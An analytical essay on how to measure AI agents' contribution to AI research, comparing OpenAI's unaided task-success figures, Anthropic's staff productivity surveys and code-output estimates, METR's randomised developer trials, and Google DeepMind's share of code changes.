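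The tasks researchers choose to delegate affect both the agents' success rate and how it changes over time. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. If a team gave its agents 30% monitoring tasks and 70% serving tasks, the overall success rate would be 41%. An even split would raise it to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers might instead delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would hide real progress. As EconoTimes notes, OpenAI cautioned that the rise from 23% to 46% does not isolate changes in capability.

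### Success with human help

The September post covered successes with and without human help. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Four to eight hours is the time a person would need for the task, although Fortune described it as the time agents had taken. An agent might finish such a task in one hour or run for a whole day.

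Counting successes that needed human help makes the agents look much more capable. If half of the successes in October still needed help, the 35% that agents completed alone would imply a total success rate of about 70%. A company that wants to know how useful agents are can reasonably count both kinds of success. The unaided rate is the right one for a comparison with METR's time horizons, in which nobody helps the model. It is unclear how much help the other successes needed, because OpenAI's records do not distinguish between a one-line hint and an hour of a researcher's time.

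The same distinction applies to OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern. OpenAI's definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it sets no success rate and allows human direction throughout. The claim could therefore be true even if the agents fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when they work alone.

Agents do less of the work that requires choosing a direction. OpenAI classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This may have begun to change by autumn. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports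 that the researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said its Codex agent helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement.

### Why running time is not output

OpenAI's mid-August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures running time, counting eight hours as one agent-workday. Before June, agents' total running time was less than humans' total working time. By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, or about 46 hours of agent time each day, according to The Rundown AI. Agent time can exceed 24 hours a day because researchers run several agents at once, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four.

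Running time can overstate output because failed attempts count in full. If two agents work on the same bug for eight hours and the researcher uses only one fix, OpenAI has used two agent-workdays for one result. Running time can also understate output, because a model that solves a problem in two hours uses half the running time of an older model that needed four. Since models are often several times faster than people on the tasks they can do, one successful agent-workday might replace several days of human work. The 3.1 figure therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much agents add. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the narrower point that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science.

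Spending on coding agents can also rise faster than their use. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures agent use at API prices, which are what OpenAI charges outside customers. The median researcher's daily use roughly quadrupled, from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, while average running time did not quite double. A median and an average can grow at different rates, but the difference also fits one of OpenAI's explanations, that researchers moved to more expensive models.

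Use is also very uneven. In October, researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agent time a day, nearly ten times as much as the median researcher. A few heavy users can therefore raise the average well above the median. OpenAI's definition of "researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The number of experiments per active experimenter is a closer measure of research output, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more computing power would have run more experiments even without agents. More experiments also may not lead to more discoveries if the extra ones test weaker ideas.

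Some of OpenAI's other records are harder to explain by extra computing power. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Agents are the most likely reason, which suggests that they remove a real source of delay. These records do not show how much research time the change saved.

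### What staff say about their own productivity

Staff can consider things that logs leave out, such as whether a piece of work was worth doing. Anthropic has asked its employees how much AI raises their productivity. Among the 16 staff it surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6, the median answer was about 2 times. For Claude Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was about 4 times. A few very high answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.

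METR criticised the February survey for its wording and for the way Anthropic followed up on worrying answers. The Mythos Preview survey has a more basic problem, which Ryan Greenblatt raises in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic called the result "consistent with our own internal experience of the model", but gave outsiders almost no details, such as what the question was or how long people spent on it. Greenblatt lists several things that "4 times" could mean:

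- **Serial labour:** AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, at 4 times the speed.
- **Parallel labour:** AI is as useful as having 4 times as many employees of the same quality.
- **Current work:** without AI, last week's work would have taken 4 times as long.
- **Share of the work:** AI does some large fraction of the total, such as 75% of the lines of code.

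The difference between these meanings can be large. A researcher might use AI to make ten charts in an hour, when each would take an hour by hand. This work is ten times faster with AI. But if, without AI, the researcher would have made only the one chart that mattered, the real gain is much smaller.

Greenblatt thinks a fourfold serial speed-up from Mythos Preview was very unlikely. His own guess was about 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering, with low confidence, and he thought that well-informed Anthropic employees were also closer to 1.5 than to 4. To show how much is at stake, he estimates how a labour speed-up L would change the speed of AI progress:

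speed of progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent is below 1 because research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI help does not increase. The fractions reflect his view that better methods supply about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the rest. He also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies his formula to several reported or proposed speed-ups.

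| Labour speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Speed of AI progress | With exponents of 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.2 times | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 2 times | Staff survey, Opus 4.6 | 1.3 times | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| 4 times | Staff survey, Mythos Preview | 1.8 times | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| 12 times | Informal staff reports on Anthropic's best internal model, autumn 2026 | 2.9 times | 1.7 to 4.1 |
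| 40 times | Anthropic's estimate of what doubling progress would take | 5.4 times | 2.3 to 9.2 |

Greenblatt bases another objection on the last row. Anthropic had said that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt's formula requires a gain of only about 5.3-fold, or about 21-fold with the exponent of 0.3, which gives labour the least weight. Both are below about 30-fold, the level above which Greenblatt warns the formula may fail. Anthropic's statement makes more sense if the survey answers measured something much weaker than serial labour.

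The later public record somewhat supports his doubts about the fourfold figure. If Anthropic's progress after April had been 1.75 times as fast as its earlier trend, its best public model would have reached about 174 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index by late October, but the best Claude models scored 166. The comparison is not a clean test, because some of those models may have been well under way before staff had Mythos Preview.

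METR's later review of Anthropic suggests a larger effect by October. Its estimates imply that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. By Greenblatt's formula, that would require a labour speed-up of about 3.7 times. Greenblatt's and METR's estimates could both be right, because Greenblatt was judging a model from April and METR was judging an organisation that had had stronger models for several months. Still, 3.7 is well below the 12 times that some staff reported. Cotra's calculation matched the staff reports better, mainly because it also accounted for new ideas becoming harder to find, which Greenblatt leaves out.

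OpenAI asked 101 people the more concrete question of what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are as productive as ten without them, having agents is equivalent to having 1.67 times as many people. This is a parallel speed-up, which Greenblatt considers much less useful than a serial one of the same size. The serial equivalent would then be below 1.67, close to his guess for Anthropic.

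The choice was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to say they would trade away half their colleagues. Still, a question about a specific trade produced a much lower number than a general question about productivity. Asking the same people both questions would show how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from differences between the two companies.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

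Code output offers a way to estimate productivity without asking anyone. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, tried to infer from this how much more research each person was producing. The simplest version of his argument combines coding and all other work in a standard economic formula:

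research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at 0.5. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. This is the same serial speed-up that Greenblatt discusses, so it can be compared directly with his 1.55.

The result depends heavily on β, and Kwa acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. Because the cube root of 8 is 2, output more than doubles only if coding took up more than a third of researchers' time. At 30%, output would be 1.9 times as high, and at 70% it would be 4.3 times as high.

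Kwa also tested the value that the simple formula assumes for the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. If σ is low, more of one kind of work is of little use without more of the other, while a high σ means that one can largely replace the other.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
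|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. That speed-up would free a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to reach eight times. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen by about 7.4 times, which is close to the actual figure.

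This reasoning assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, and that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Kwa relaxed part of the second assumption by letting AI speed up routine code more than important code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in output per person by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code. Kwa's version with routine and important code then gives between 1.84 and 2.08, a range that includes a doubling. He doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase than this. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, yet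 output rose to 5.8 times that level in the next quarter and then to 8 times.

Researchers may also write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. At METR, Kwa has seen people build a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redo an entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Some may spend more time coding than is useful because AI has made it more enjoyable. Kwa considers all these effects plausible but thinks they would have to be very large to bring the gain below 2. His central estimate is about 2.5.

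Nate Rush, also at METR, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Under the simple formula, that gives only 1.6 times as much research, nearly the same as Greenblatt's guess. Neither of Rush's corrections is extreme, so the code count alone can't establish that research output has doubled.

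Anthropic could narrow the disagreement with data it already has. It could take samples of code written by people and by AI, remove every line the programs don't need, and compare how much remains. It could also publish how much of the new code is for research and how much is for products, since a surge in product features would increase the amount of code without speeding up research.

Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling its progress could be true even if Kwa is right. If computing power for experiments stayed the same, a labour gain of 2.83 times would make research on better methods about 1.77 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula also accounts for the share of progress that comes from larger training runs, and this lowers the overall speed-up to about 1.5 times.

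### Randomised trials

Logs and surveys both lack a comparison with the same people working without AI. METR tried to provide one in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Kwa recalls that they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

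The trial used tools that are now well out of date, so the slowdown it found is weak evidence about current agents. The developers' mistake is still relevant to staff surveys, because they were sure they had got faster when they had got slower. Inexperience with AI explains part of that error, according to Kwa, and it would not apply to Anthropic's staff. Those staff may still misjudge the size of a real gain.

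METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers these results only very weak evidence of how much.

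The trial had become unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that each take 4 hours by hand and 3.8 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 72 hours to about 34, which more than doubles the developer's speed. But if nobody would have done the two long tasks without AI, counting 36 hours saved on them overstates the benefit, for the same reason as with the extra charts.

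The submitted tasks had problems too. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to recruit people who valued AI highly. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's data to look for larger effects among the submitted tasks. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and an estimated 25% for the developer who gained most. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks biased the result downwards, since developers could tell in advance which tasks AI would help with more. The analysis can't show how large the gain was on tasks that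 never entered the trial.

In its February 2026 update, METR therefore withdrew the trial as a measure of current productivity and did not offer another reliable number to replace "19% slower". It proposed shorter and better-paid experiments, closer observation of how developers use AI, and tests in which everyone does the same fixed task. Its later pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 used a fixed task, which stops people from choosing only the work that suits them but doesn't capture the variety of real projects. None of these trials took place inside a frontier laboratory, where staff have stronger models, more computing power and colleagues who build the tools they use.

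### Unaided work at three companies

Google DeepMind's published figure sounds much less impressive than OpenAI's. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, leaving about 12% that AI handled alone. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

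| Company | Figure | What the percentage is a share of | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% in October | Delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours | No intervention |
| Anthropic | 26% in August | AI research and development work, weighted by human working time | A person gives a broad prompt and supervises |
| Google DeepMind | About 12%, reported in October | Code changes | No steering or contribution |

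These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each company measures something different. OpenAI counts only tasks its researchers chose to give to agents, so the tasks they kept for themselves don't lower its score. Anthropic includes work that nobody delegated, but it counts Claude as leading even when a person supervises, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Google's measure is strict about human involvement, since a single correction could move a change into the 88%.

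The figures could come from the same level of ability. If a company's researchers delegated a quarter of their code changes and agents finished 46% of those without help, agents would have handled about 12% of all changes on their own. OpenAI could test this by publishing the share of tasks its researchers delegate, and Google by publishing a success rate for the tasks its staff delegate.
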